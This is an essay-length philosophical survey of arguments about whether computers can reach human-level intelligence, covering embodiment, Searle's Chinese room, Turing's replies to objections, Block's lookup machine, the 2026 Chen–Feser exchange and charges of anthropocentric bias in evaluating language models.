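Some people regard a computer's lack of a body as the decisive difference. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the strong claim that physical limits, the energy needed to stay alive, and the constant link between sensing and moving are part of what intelligence is. If this is a definition, it settles how to use the word "intelligence" but not which tasks a machine could perform. If it is a claim about performance, its defenders need evidence that nothing without a living body could do the tasks.

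Brey asks whether intelligence always needs a body or needs one only to develop. Catching a ball or threading a needle may well depend on muscles and senses as much as on the brain. Abstract reasoning seems different, because people who lose limbs or become paralysed can still do it. But children first learn numbers by handling and counting objects, so even abstract thought may grow out of bodily skill. A machine might then need a body while it is learning, even if it could do without one afterwards.

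Turing thought that a machine could learn without legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind as a small child and still received an education, because she and her teacher could communicate by other means. Her case shows that a person can learn without sight and hearing, but not that she could have learned without a body, since she learned language through touch. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence needs some connection between symbols and what they stand for, and that a body, even a simulated one, is enough to provide it but not necessary. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) holds that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the body, but it likewise argues against tying intelligence in general to one kind of body or to having a body at all.

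Even if a body is necessary, engineers can connect a computer to one. Cameras and pressure sensors turn light and touch into numbers, a program works on the numbers, and motors turn its output into movement. *What General Intelligence Requires* itself calls two recent systems, OpenVLA and pi-0, a real advance. Their developers trained them on pictures, instructions and recorded movements from real robots. A Turing machine, like a brain, needs a body to pick up a cup.

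Dreyfus anticipated this reply. He wrote that adding wheels and mechanical hands would not be enough, because a computer would control them in the wrong way. To bring a hand to a block, a program of his time calculated the position of each in space and then a path between them. The calculation became harder with each joint added to the arm, and he had heard that an elaborate arm at MIT had still never moved. In ping-pong, the program would also have to finish calculating before the ball arrived. He argued that people make no such calculations when they move, for example to scratch their backs.

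Papert had answered an earlier version of the ping-pong argument by saying that whether a particular arm can move fast and precisely enough to meet a ball is a routine technical problem. A philosophy of experience could not settle it. Dreyfus was right that calculating every movement from geometry was a clumsy way to control an arm, but the fault was in that particular method.

Dreyfus offered an account of how people acquire skills without calculation. Someone waves a hand about at random, happens to touch something, and finds that this satisfies a need. She then repeats what she did, following only the principle "Do that again". Dreyfus meant this as an alternative to calculation, but it closely resembles reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements, receives a reward when one succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat it. In 1950, Turing had already proposed teaching a machine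 partly by rewards and punishments.

As with the goals that Roli and colleagues discuss, a robot's designers choose its reward, while a baby's needs come from being alive. Someone could argue that only a creature that can go hungry can learn everything people learn. Dreyfus allowed that an artificial creature might succeed if its parts were sufficiently like human ones, so he saw digital control as the obstacle, not artificiality. To show that computers are limited by their lack of hunger, one would have to find a task that hunger makes possible and show that no other signal would suffice.

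## The view that machines can only simulate intelligence

Penrose, Dreyfus, and Landgrebe and Smith all expected computers to fall short of some human abilities. Searle's argument in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) would apply even if computers matched all of them. He imagined a program whose written answers nobody could tell from a person's, and argued that a computer running it would understand none of them.

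### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, people will answer no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the computer literally understood the story. Searle called their position "strong AI", the view that the right program gives a computer a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer only as a tool for studying minds.

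To test strong AI, he imagined doing the computer's job himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
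4. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers. He knows none of this.
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's.

The person in the room still does not understand a word of Chinese. Yet he has everything that a computer would have from running the program, so Searle concluded that the computer would not understand Chinese either. The person could follow any other program in the same way, so a better program would not help. Searle later restated the argument as three claims: programs work only on syntax (the form and arrangement of symbols), minds have semantics (the meaning of symbols), and syntax is not enough for semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's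 *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that he uses the story of the room to support the last claim.

According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese, and the man in the room is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, but he still would not understand Chinese. He would not know, for example, which symbol means "hamburger".

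This answer assumes that if anything in the man understood Chinese, he would understand it too. The philosopher David Cole disputes this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose Searle is the man, and someone asks him in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not give Searle's height or breakfast, because his memories and beliefs play no part in producing them. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against it. Cole's argument shows that Searle cannot rule out this second mind by examining his own, but it does not establish that the second mind exists.

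Searle was embarrassed to answer the systems reply. He found it hard to imagine how anyone "not in the grip of an ideology" could think that a man and some bits of paper might jointly understand Chinese. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, pointed out that Searle both ridiculed the reply and admitted he had trouble taking it seriously. To that extent Searle was arguing from incredulity. The idea is strange, but so is the fact that billions of cells jointly understand English when none of them does so alone.

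The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can connect its symbols with real hamburgers. Searle observed that anyone who says this has already conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs. He knows neither fact and only has more symbols to match. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with him about the original room but not about the robot. Fodor argued that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a word and the world, but that it does not follow that every link is wrong. That seems correct, though Fodor could not say which links would be right.

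Searle believed that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. He thought an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too, perhaps even one with a different chemistry. He also set no limit on what computers can do. He said a system could have human capacities in some area without intentionality, the technical term for the way thoughts are about things. His desk adding machine, for instance, could calculate without having thoughts about numbers.

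The Chinese room therefore does not help anyone who doubts that computers will match human performance. Such a sceptic needs the premise that nothing can perform at human level without understanding. The man in the room does not understand Chinese, yet he performs at human level in the written language. Searle only supposed that such a program could exist, so his story does not disprove the premise, but it does not support it either.

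### Turing's reply to the argument from consciousness

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised a related objection in a 1949 lecture. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. Even an excellent sonnet would not be enough to meet this condition, because the condition concerns how the machine came to write it.

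Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Instead of arguing about this continually, people keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing suggested testing machines with the kind of oral examination that shows whether a pupil understands something or has merely learned it by heart. In his example, the examiner asks why the first line of a sonnet mentions a summer's day when "a winter's day" would scan just as well. The machine says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that kept answering this well as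 "an easy contrivance".

Searle later answered this kind of reply by saying that he was asking what he attributes to other people when he says they have minds, not how he knows that they have them. He also pointed out that people credit dogs and monkeys with minds partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours, and not only because of how they behave. These are good answers to anyone who thinks an oral examination can prove a machine conscious, but Turing did not claim that. He agreed that consciousness is mysterious and said only that nobody has to solve the mystery before finding out whether a machine can play the imitation game.

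Turing suspected that many predictions about what machines will never do rest on the argument from consciousness. When someone says that no machine could have a sense of humour, for example, describing a method a machine might use rarely persuades them, because the method has to be mechanical and they consider any mechanical method "really rather base".

### A machine with every conversation on file

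Even so, how a machine produces its answers can matter. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) described a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test with no intelligence. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Block imagined a large and clever team listing all those in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what one particular person would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine finds those that begin A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

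Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other, by passing each grandmaster's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant, but the grandmasters think of all the moves.

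The list would be far too long for anyone to make, but that does not weaken the argument. Block was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers to any questions. Such a definition has to cover every conceivable case, so a machine that is merely conceivable can refute it. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that something about the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. But Block has specified that every answer is sensible, and it is hard to see what a judge could notice within the hour. Block therefore seems right that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence but not the same thing, and that knowledge of how a system works can override that evidence.

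Block's argument does little to support the view that machines can only simulate intelligence. It rules out one way of producing answers, looking them up in a list, even though a machine that does this can talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for an hour. It leaves open which other ways count as intelligent. Block allowed that engineers might one day give a machine ways of learning and solving problems, and said that its intelligence would then be its own and not its designers'. He also imagined Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds work very differently, and he called it "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent.

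### Feser's argument

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that language models already have human-level intelligence. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, was written by four researchers at the University of California San Diego and published in *Nature* in February 2026. It starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, with breadth across many subjects and depth in each. According to Johnson, who described the article for the university, they sorted the evidence into three levels: adequate conversation, expert problem-solving, and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the first two.

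The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses them of begging the question and makes three complaints about their definition. He argues that it is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because an imitation of intelligence could satisfy it, just as pyrite could pass for gold if people defined gold by its colour. Finally, he objects that they list things that intelligence makes possible without saying what intelligence is, much as describing water as clear and liquid at room temperature leaves out the chemical composition that makes it water.

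Feser defines intelligence as the connected capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition to another. He argues that no computer has these capacities because computers respond only to the physical form of symbols. The letters of the word "love" usually express the concept of love, so a program that keeps track of the letters can write as though it had the concept. Sometimes the word doesn't express that concept, and then the program may make a mistake that shows it lacks the concept. More data or a better algorithm might prevent the mistake, but Feser says the result would only be "a more convincing simulation". He compares AI to stage magic. Conjurors use sleight of hand, so even if real magic existed, they would not be doing it, however good their tricks became. He considers this a simple point about methods, not a hypothesis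 that further evidence could support or undermine.

Feser is right that defining intelligence as success at tasks doesn't prove that a machine grasps meanings. But Chen and colleagues call intelligence a functional property, one that depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. If intelligence is such a property, performance on tasks is the right kind of evidence for it. They can also avoid circular reasoning by naming the tasks, such as proving theorems or planning a journey, without calling them cognitive.

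Feser's own argument also depends on a premise his opponents dispute, that a system that responds only to physical form cannot grasp meaning. Neurons also respond only to physical signals, as a reader pointed out in the comments under his essay by posting a reply written by the AI model Claude. Another reader, a neuroscientist who agrees with Feser, answered that this is why their tradition, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, holds that the intellect is immaterial. On this view, a brain by itself cannot grasp meaning, and neither can any other purely material system.

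That answer is consistent, but it makes the case against computers depend on a much larger claim about human beings. Feser defends that claim in his book *Immortal Souls*, but someone who rejects it has no reason to accept the comparison with stage magic. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand is the wrong method for real magic, but people disagree about which methods could produce intelligence. Searle also thought that symbols are not enough, but he believed that the biology of the brain produces understanding without anything immaterial.

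*Nature* later published a letter with a different objection. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argued that Chen and colleagues had treated people and language models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs, when only people are black boxes. Our concept of intelligence comes from human beings, and nobody fully knows how their minds work. Engineers designed language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do, without appeal to understanding. He does not say that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but to establish it he would want evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

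Vannacci has a point about evidence. We know more about how language models came to exist than about minds, and Block's machine shows why such knowledge can matter. But no computer could pass the test he proposes, because its program, data and inputs always account for what it does, however well it does it. People might also fail the test if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, and nobody would conclude that human beings had never been intelligent. It is also unclear how much "predicting the next piece of text" explains. The phrase describes what developers train a model to do, but a model could do it in many ways, some much more like thinking than others. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

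### What a system does and what it is

These writers partly mean different things by "human-level intelligence". Chen and colleagues use the phrase to describe what a system can do. Similarly, the AI researcher and historian Nils Nilsson, quoted by Oxford University Press (2024), said that the field's real prize is to build artefacts that can do most of what people do, especially the things that seem to require intelligence. Feser uses the phrase for what a system is, and he treats its success at tasks as at best a sign of that.

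On Feser's reading, the argument may well succeed, because perhaps no program ever grasps a meaning just by running. In that case, a machine could do every intellectual job a person can do and still lack human-level intelligence in his sense. A hospital that wanted its scans read correctly would still have no reason to reject such a machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes too far in suggesting that if machines came to use language as well as people in every context, "real" understanding would be undetectable, have no effects and not matter. Understanding might have large effects in people even if something else produced the same effects in machines, just as a heart pumps blood even though a mechanical pump can replace it. Understanding can also matter for reasons unrelated to tasks, since a widow who receives a kind letter may care very much whether anyone meant it.

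### Storms and sums

Searle thought it should have been obvious that a simulation of understanding does not understand. A computer simulation of a rainstorm gets nobody wet, and a simulation of photosynthesis produces no sugar. Whether simulated thinking also fails to be the real thing depends on the kind of simulation. Grinnell College's *Another Objection to the Turing Test* explains Copeland's distinction between simulations that lack essential features of the original, such as an actor's death on stage, and those that are the real thing produced in an unusual way, such as vitamin C made in a factory.

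Rain has to be made of water, so a simulated storm is no more real than an actor's death on stage. Conscious Entities' *dancing pixies* (2009) objects that rain is an example of something whose physical composition is essential to it. The comparison begs the question, because whether this is also true of the mind is the point in dispute. Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness*, grants that the comparison is a useful reminder that a simulation can lack the properties of the thing it simulates, but denies that it is by itself an argument about consciousness.

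A program that simulates addition also adds. Suppose a phone app imitates an old pocket calculator. A shopkeeper types 47 + 86 and the app displays 133. She would be puzzled if someone told her that the app had only simulated the addition and that she still had to do the real one. A simulated storm doesn't wet the streets, because that takes water, but the result of an addition is a number, and the app has produced the right one.

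Some philosophers would say that a calculator does not really calculate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, according to weak AI, even a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. Hauser's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* shows how hard it is to settle the matter. His calculator, Cal, seems to calculate, and calculating seems to be a kind of thinking, so it seems to follow that Cal thinks, which most people would deny. Hauser argues that requiring autonomy or self-consciousness for real calculation would either disqualify some of our own calculations or be impossible to check. A shopkeeper can still use a calculator to give the right change without deciding whether it really calculates.

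Much of the work for which people need intelligence is more like a sum than a storm, because it produces information. A translation is useful if it is accurate, and a proof is valid if each step follows, whatever went on inside the translator or the mathematician. Block imagined a computer that works out the path of every particle in your body and so types exactly what you would type in a philosophical discussion. He thought it would only be mimicking philosophy. He may be right, but its arguments would be the same as yours and just as good. The neuroscientist who defended Feser similarly accepted that AI-generated music is real music, just as a music box plays real music without being a musician.

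The comparison with stage magic fails for the same reason. A magician who seems to pluck coins out of the air had them all along, so the trick does not give him the extra money that real magic would. But a correct translation gives its readers what they wanted from a translator, even if the program that wrote it understood neither language.

Simulating something does not always produce it. A simulated storm gets nothing wet, and a simulated bricklayer builds no wall unless the program controls a real arm. Consciousness might also be missing from a simulation, and the fact that a pocket calculator really does arithmetic does not rule this out.

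### Is there a task that machines will never perform?

One reader of Feser's essay asked whether any specific behaviour requires intelligence and will therefore never be possible for computers. Another replied that behaviour has nothing to do with the argument. Feser names no such behaviour in the essay. He does say that AI programs often make revealing mistakes, but he allows that further work might eliminate them.

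Searle doesn't name a task that computers can't do either, and he rules out conversation, the most obvious candidate, by supposing that the man's Chinese answers are perfect. Nor does the difference between syntax and semantics support Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that programs will fail when they meet something new, because the man in the room has a rule for every question, including the surprising ones. A sceptic who makes that prediction would need some other reason to think that no set of rules could cope with surprises, and would have to rely on the arguments of Dreyfus or of Landgrebe and Smith.

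## The critics' case that a difference alone proves nothing

The arguments from Gödel's theorem, complexity, the brain and the nature of understanding have each met specific objections. Some critics also object more generally that no difference between minds and computers can by itself show what computers cannot do. Turing made an early version of this objection in 1950. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a computer would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. This would not show that the man could not think, just as failing to pass for a man would not show that a machine could not think in a way "very different from what a man does". If thinking can take more than one form, listing how computers differ from people does not settle how well computers can perform.

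### Generalising from familiar machines

Turing collected objections of the form "you will never be able to make a machine do X", where X included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. People usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising, without realising it, from the machines they had seen. A man sees thousands of machines in his lifetime. They are ugly, each does one narrow job, and they are useless for even a slightly different one, so he concludes that all machines must be like this.

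Turing compared this to the way a burnt child learns to fear fire. Experience can mislead when the sample is small or one-sided. Most English children, he wrote, might decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The machines people knew in 1950 were such a sample, because nearly all of them had very little storage. Until shortly before then, a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare. Turing thought the complaint that machines cannot behave in many different ways was really a complaint about their lack of storage.

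He offered no evidence that people formed their opinions this way, and a badly formed opinion can still be true. But he was right about the sample. People today have seen a far wider variety of machines than anyone had in 1950, so their generalisations are better, though they still cover only machines that people have already built.

Some of the supposed disabilities disappear once someone states them clearly. "Machines cannot make mistakes" is true if it means that an abstract machine, which exists only in mathematics, never breaks down, but false if it means that a machine never reaches a wrong conclusion. A machine that learns from examples will sometimes learn the wrong thing. Turing accepted that some disabilities matter. He thought it would be idiotic to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but he admitted that the inability to enjoy them contributed to other disabilities,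 such as a difficulty in making friends with people in the way people make friends with each other.

The objection that machines never originate anything goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Babbage's Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that this did not rule out a machine that could think for itself, because Lovelace had only seen no evidence of one. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal design, so if any digital computer can originate things, the Engine could have imitated it, given enough storage and speed and the right program. Lovelace could have described all the Engine's parts correctly without knowing what all its possible programs would do.

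### An argument about rules

Turing also examined what he called the argument from informality of behaviour. It starts from the point, which he accepted, that no rules of conduct cover every situation. He admitted that he might not do the rest of the argument justice, but he thought it ran roughly like this:

1. If a man regulated his life by a definite set of rules of conduct, he would be a machine.
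2. No man has such a set of rules.
3. Therefore no man is a machine.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises, because the first premise describes one way of being a machine and leaves open whether there are others. The same reasoning would show that no cat is a mammal, since every dog is a mammal and no cat is a dog. Turing called this fault an "undistributed middle", though logicians would now usually call it denying the antecedent.

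The argument becomes valid if the first premise is reversed to "if a man is a machine, he regulates his life by a definite set of rules of conduct". But Turing used "rules of conduct" to mean instructions that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as "stop at a red light". A clock is a machine but follows no such instructions, so the reversed premise is false of machines in general.

Turing considered a better repair, which replaces rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, meaning laws of nature as they apply to a man's body. He accepted that anything governed by complete laws of this sort is some kind of machine, and that any such machine obeys such laws. The argument is then valid, but its second premise becomes the claim that no complete laws govern human behaviour. People can tell fairly easily that they have no complete rulebook for life, but it is harder to tell that there are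 no complete laws, because people can look for laws only by observing, and nobody could ever say that they had searched long enough.

Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next one. The program obeyed definite laws, so an observer who searched for years without finding them would have been wrong to conclude that there were none.

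Even a sound version of this argument would show only that people are not machines. To show that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence, it would need another premise about what machines can do.

### Is a proof the only thing that counts?

Rapaport argues that only a mathematical or logical proof could show that some part of cognition is beyond computers. Whether something is computable is a question in mathematics and logic, so failing to find a program for it is not enough to show that it cannot be computed.

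His model is the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program H could tell, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D, which reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text as input. If H answers yes, D loops forever, and if H answers no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

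Rapaport finds no generally accepted proof that cognition is not computable. Lucas's argument comes closest, but most logicians reject it. Rapaport allows that the felt quality of experiences, such as seeing red, may be an exception. He concludes that there is no scientific reason to believe that cognition will turn out not to be computable.

The standard is right for the claim that no Turing machine could do something, because that claim covers every possible program, but it is too strict for the claim that nobody will ever build a computer that does it. Rapaport sets physical limits aside, and he accepts that perfect chess is computable but not achievable in practice. A computable task can take far too long to be practical. If the shortest possible method for a task takes 2^200 steps, or about 10^60, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need more than a trillion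 trillion times the present age of the universe to finish it.

A sceptic who showed that human-level conversation was such a task would have answered the question most people have, though she would have to explain how people manage it in seconds. She might not need a mathematical proof. A well-supported physical law that limited what computers could do would be as good a reason to give up as the laws of thermodynamics are to give up on perpetual motion.

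Rapaport also raises a second difficulty. Mathematicians can prove things only about precisely defined objects, and "cognition" is a vague word, so it may be impossible to prove that cognition is uncomputable even if it is. A sceptic would have to pick some part of cognition, define it exactly and prove that no program could compute it. This weakens the case for optimism, because we learn little from the lack of a proof about cognition as a whole if nobody could produce one.

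In his final summary, Rapaport claims more than his argument supports. He moves from the lack of a generally accepted proof to "There is no reason to believe that AI will not succeed." But a reason can fall short of proof. He describes the computability of cognition as a working hypothesis, which researchers support by writing programs and testing them. If successful programs count in its favour, repeated failure to write them must count against it, at least a little.

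### Premises that already contain the conclusion

Consider a short argument that many people find natural:

1. Nothing without living cells can be intelligent.
2. Computers have no living cells.
3. Therefore no computer can be intelligent.

The argument is valid, and its second premise is true of ordinary computers. Whether the argument begs the question depends on the reasons for its first premise. The premises of every valid argument already contain its conclusion, so pointing this out is not enough to show that this one begs the question.

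A better test is to imagine a woman who knows plenty of biology and computing but is undecided about machine intelligence, and to ask what could persuade her that intelligence needs living cells. If the only reason given is that a mere machine could never be intelligent, the argument begs the question, because she would have to accept its conclusion before she could accept its premise.

A person undecided about whether computers can reach human-level intelligence can still agree that every intelligent thing so far has had living cells. Citing this fact against computers therefore does not beg the question, but it is weak support. Until inventors built the first adding machines in the seventeenth century, everything that could add had living cells too. Biologists would give her a much better reason if they found that cells do something that human-level performance requires, and that no program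 could do it or make up for its absence. She could check such a finding about cells and tasks.

If "intelligent" means being alive in a certain way, the conclusion that a computer cannot be intelligent is true by definition and does not limit what a computer could do.

Rapaport finds similar circular reasoning in Searle's view that only something with the same causal powers as a brain could understand anything. Searle describes these powers as the ones that can produce perception, understanding, learning and so on. That may be true, but it doesn't give us a way to find out whether a computer has them.

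In *Could a machine think?*, the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland (1990) accuse Searle of begging the question elsewhere in his argument, with the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. The AI researchers he was criticising were working on the assumption that the right arrangement of symbols, properly connected to the world, would produce a mind. Searle's premise contradicts this assumption and is almost identical to his conclusion that programs are not enough for minds. The Churchlands say it carries "90 percent of the weight" of that conclusion. But Searle offered the story of the Chinese room as a reason for the premise, so the charge is fair only if the story fails to support it. That depends on how far to trust the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

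Critics of the sceptics can beg the question as well. Churchland and Churchland write that Church and Turing's results guarantee that a suitable computer could produce a conscious person's conversation, whatever function lies behind it. They add that this function is "presumably effective", meaning that a step-by-step method could work it out. Penrose would deny that such a method exists. Feser likewise complains that the case for human-level AI is "riddled with begged questions".

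### The mill and the magnet

In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive. He asked his readers to suppose it had grown in proportion until they could walk into it as they would a mill. Inside, he said, they would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that could explain a perception.

To judge whether this is more than incredulity, we can ask what the visitors would see if the machine had the ability in question. Suppose somebody enlarged a chess computer to the size of a mill. The visitors would see switches opening and closing, but no threat to the queen or plan to attack the king. They might reasonably say that nothing in the building could account for good chess, but the machine would still beat them. Their impression is no evidence about its play, because they would have had the same impression whether or not it could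 play.

The visitors' mistake is to look only at the smallest parts. Dennett, whom Rapaport quotes, describes a programmer who starts with the whole task, such as answering questions. She divides it among several imaginary helpers, each of which remembers, compares or checks something. She then divides each helper's job among stupider helpers, and continues until a helper only has to say which of two numbers is larger, which a machine can do. No helper at any stage needs to understand the whole task.

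This explains how intelligent performance can come from parts that are not intelligent, and so it answers the mill as an argument about performance. It is a weaker answer about perception, which was Leibniz's subject, because a description of helpers comparing numbers does not make it obvious why there should be any experience. But someone walking through an enlarged brain would also see no experience, only cells and drifting chemicals, and nothing that looked like the taste of milk. Anyone who takes the mill to prove that machines cannot perceive must therefore say the same about brains, as Leibniz was willing to do, or explain why looking inside is a good test for machines but a bad one for brains.

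In a 1952 radio discussion quoted by Rapaport, Turing said that once people can see how a process works, they dismiss it as "unimaginative donkey-work". If someone would dismiss every possible mechanism this way, her reaction is not evidence about any particular one.

Churchland and Churchland made the same point with an argument that copies the form of Searle's. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. They imagine a contemporary who replies:

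1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not enough for luminance.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

To support the third step, he describes a man in a dark room who waves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell this should produce electromagnetic waves and so light up the room, but the room is pitch-black.

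Maxwell was right. Waving a magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light, but the man waves it too slowly, by a factor of about 10^15, to produce visible light. If he waves it once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, and human eyes respond only to waves shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre. The objector drew the wrong conclusion because he did not know that the speed mattered. Churchland and Churchland think that Searle may be in the same position. People know too little about what understanding is to tell, by picturing a man with a rule book, whether enough of the right symbol manipulation would produce it.

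The critics list others who wrongly thought something was impossible because they could not imagine it. George Berkeley could not see how waves in the air could be sound, William Blake and Goethe could not believe that light could consist of particles alone, and well into the twentieth century some people could not imagine that lifeless matter could be organised into something alive.

Searle's defenders can point out that Maxwell had testable equations connecting electromagnetic waves to light, while nobody has a comparable theory of how symbols come to have meaning. The luminous room therefore does not show that programs can understand, and Churchland and Churchland do not say that it does. They grant that Searle's premise may be true and deny only that he knows it is.

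Churchland and Churchland also raise a problem of scale. Searle had imagined a network of neurons as a gymnasium full of people passing messages, and thought it obvious that this would not understand Chinese either. They calculate that, because a brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than 10^3 connections each, using one person for each neuron and a child to run along each connection would take at least 10^14 people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. An intuition about a gymnasium is therefore about a far smaller system than a brain.

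### When an intuition is fair evidence

Intuitions deserve some weight. An engineer who has built fifty bridges may feel that a design is too weak before she can say why, and it would be wise to check the design. She has made similar judgements before and found out which were right, so she would probably not have the feeling if the bridge were sound. But nobody has had that kind of practice in judging whether enormous systems of simple parts can think.

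Intuitions are also fair evidence about what words mean, as with Block's machine that looks up every reply in a list. We know exactly how that machine works, so we can say what it lacks, whereas we know only that Leibniz's mill has parts that push one another.

Turing mentioned another reason for caution, that people want to be superior to the rest of creation. He thought intellectuals might feel this most strongly, because they value thinking most. This wish does not make the intuition false, and enthusiasts' hopes can distort their judgement too. But if people would be reluctant to call machines intelligent whatever the facts were, their reluctance is poor evidence about the facts.

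### Standards that people would fail

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe how a preference for the human way of doing things can affect scientific tests. They distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions. Psychologists know that either can occur without the other. For example, a student may do well by cheating, or may know the subject but do badly because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models often recognize that a model can perform well without being competent, but overlook that a competent model can perform badly.

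In one of their examples, Lakretz and colleagues compared how people and language models handle verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. The people did better. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When he added a few examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

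In another case, the same model gave a wrong answer or a right one depending on how much computing it could do first. In the test sentence, someone putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to choose what that was. After only a few rounds of internal processing it preferred "jars", but after more rounds it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". A tester who allowed only a few rounds would have concluded that the model could not solve the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a human parallel, a child who fails a test of understanding other people's false beliefs because she does not follow the wording of the question.

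A second error, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a competence because its mechanism is not human. A network that learned its own general method of addition could still add, just as the calculator that multiplies by doubling can still multiply. A network that had only memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent, because it could not work out a sum outside the table. Competence depends on how general and flexible the method is, which researchers can investigate by testing the network on new cases and studying its inner workings.

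The accusation of bias can itself be unfair. Chen and colleagues used it against people who say that general intelligence needs a body. They pointed out that everyone would call a bodiless alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on their article by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner replied that many people who demand a body are happy to call molluscs intelligent, so they can hardly be demanding a human one. He added that Hawking did have a body. Both replies are good. An accusation of bias does not settle whether intelligence needs a body, which depends on what the body contributes.

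In the same discussion, Maudlin defended the use of known differences as evidence. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. But if they learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. He argued that when a person gives a good answer, we have reason to think she produced it roughly as we would, but we don't have that reason with a computer. He concluded that requiring more evidence from the computer is not bias.

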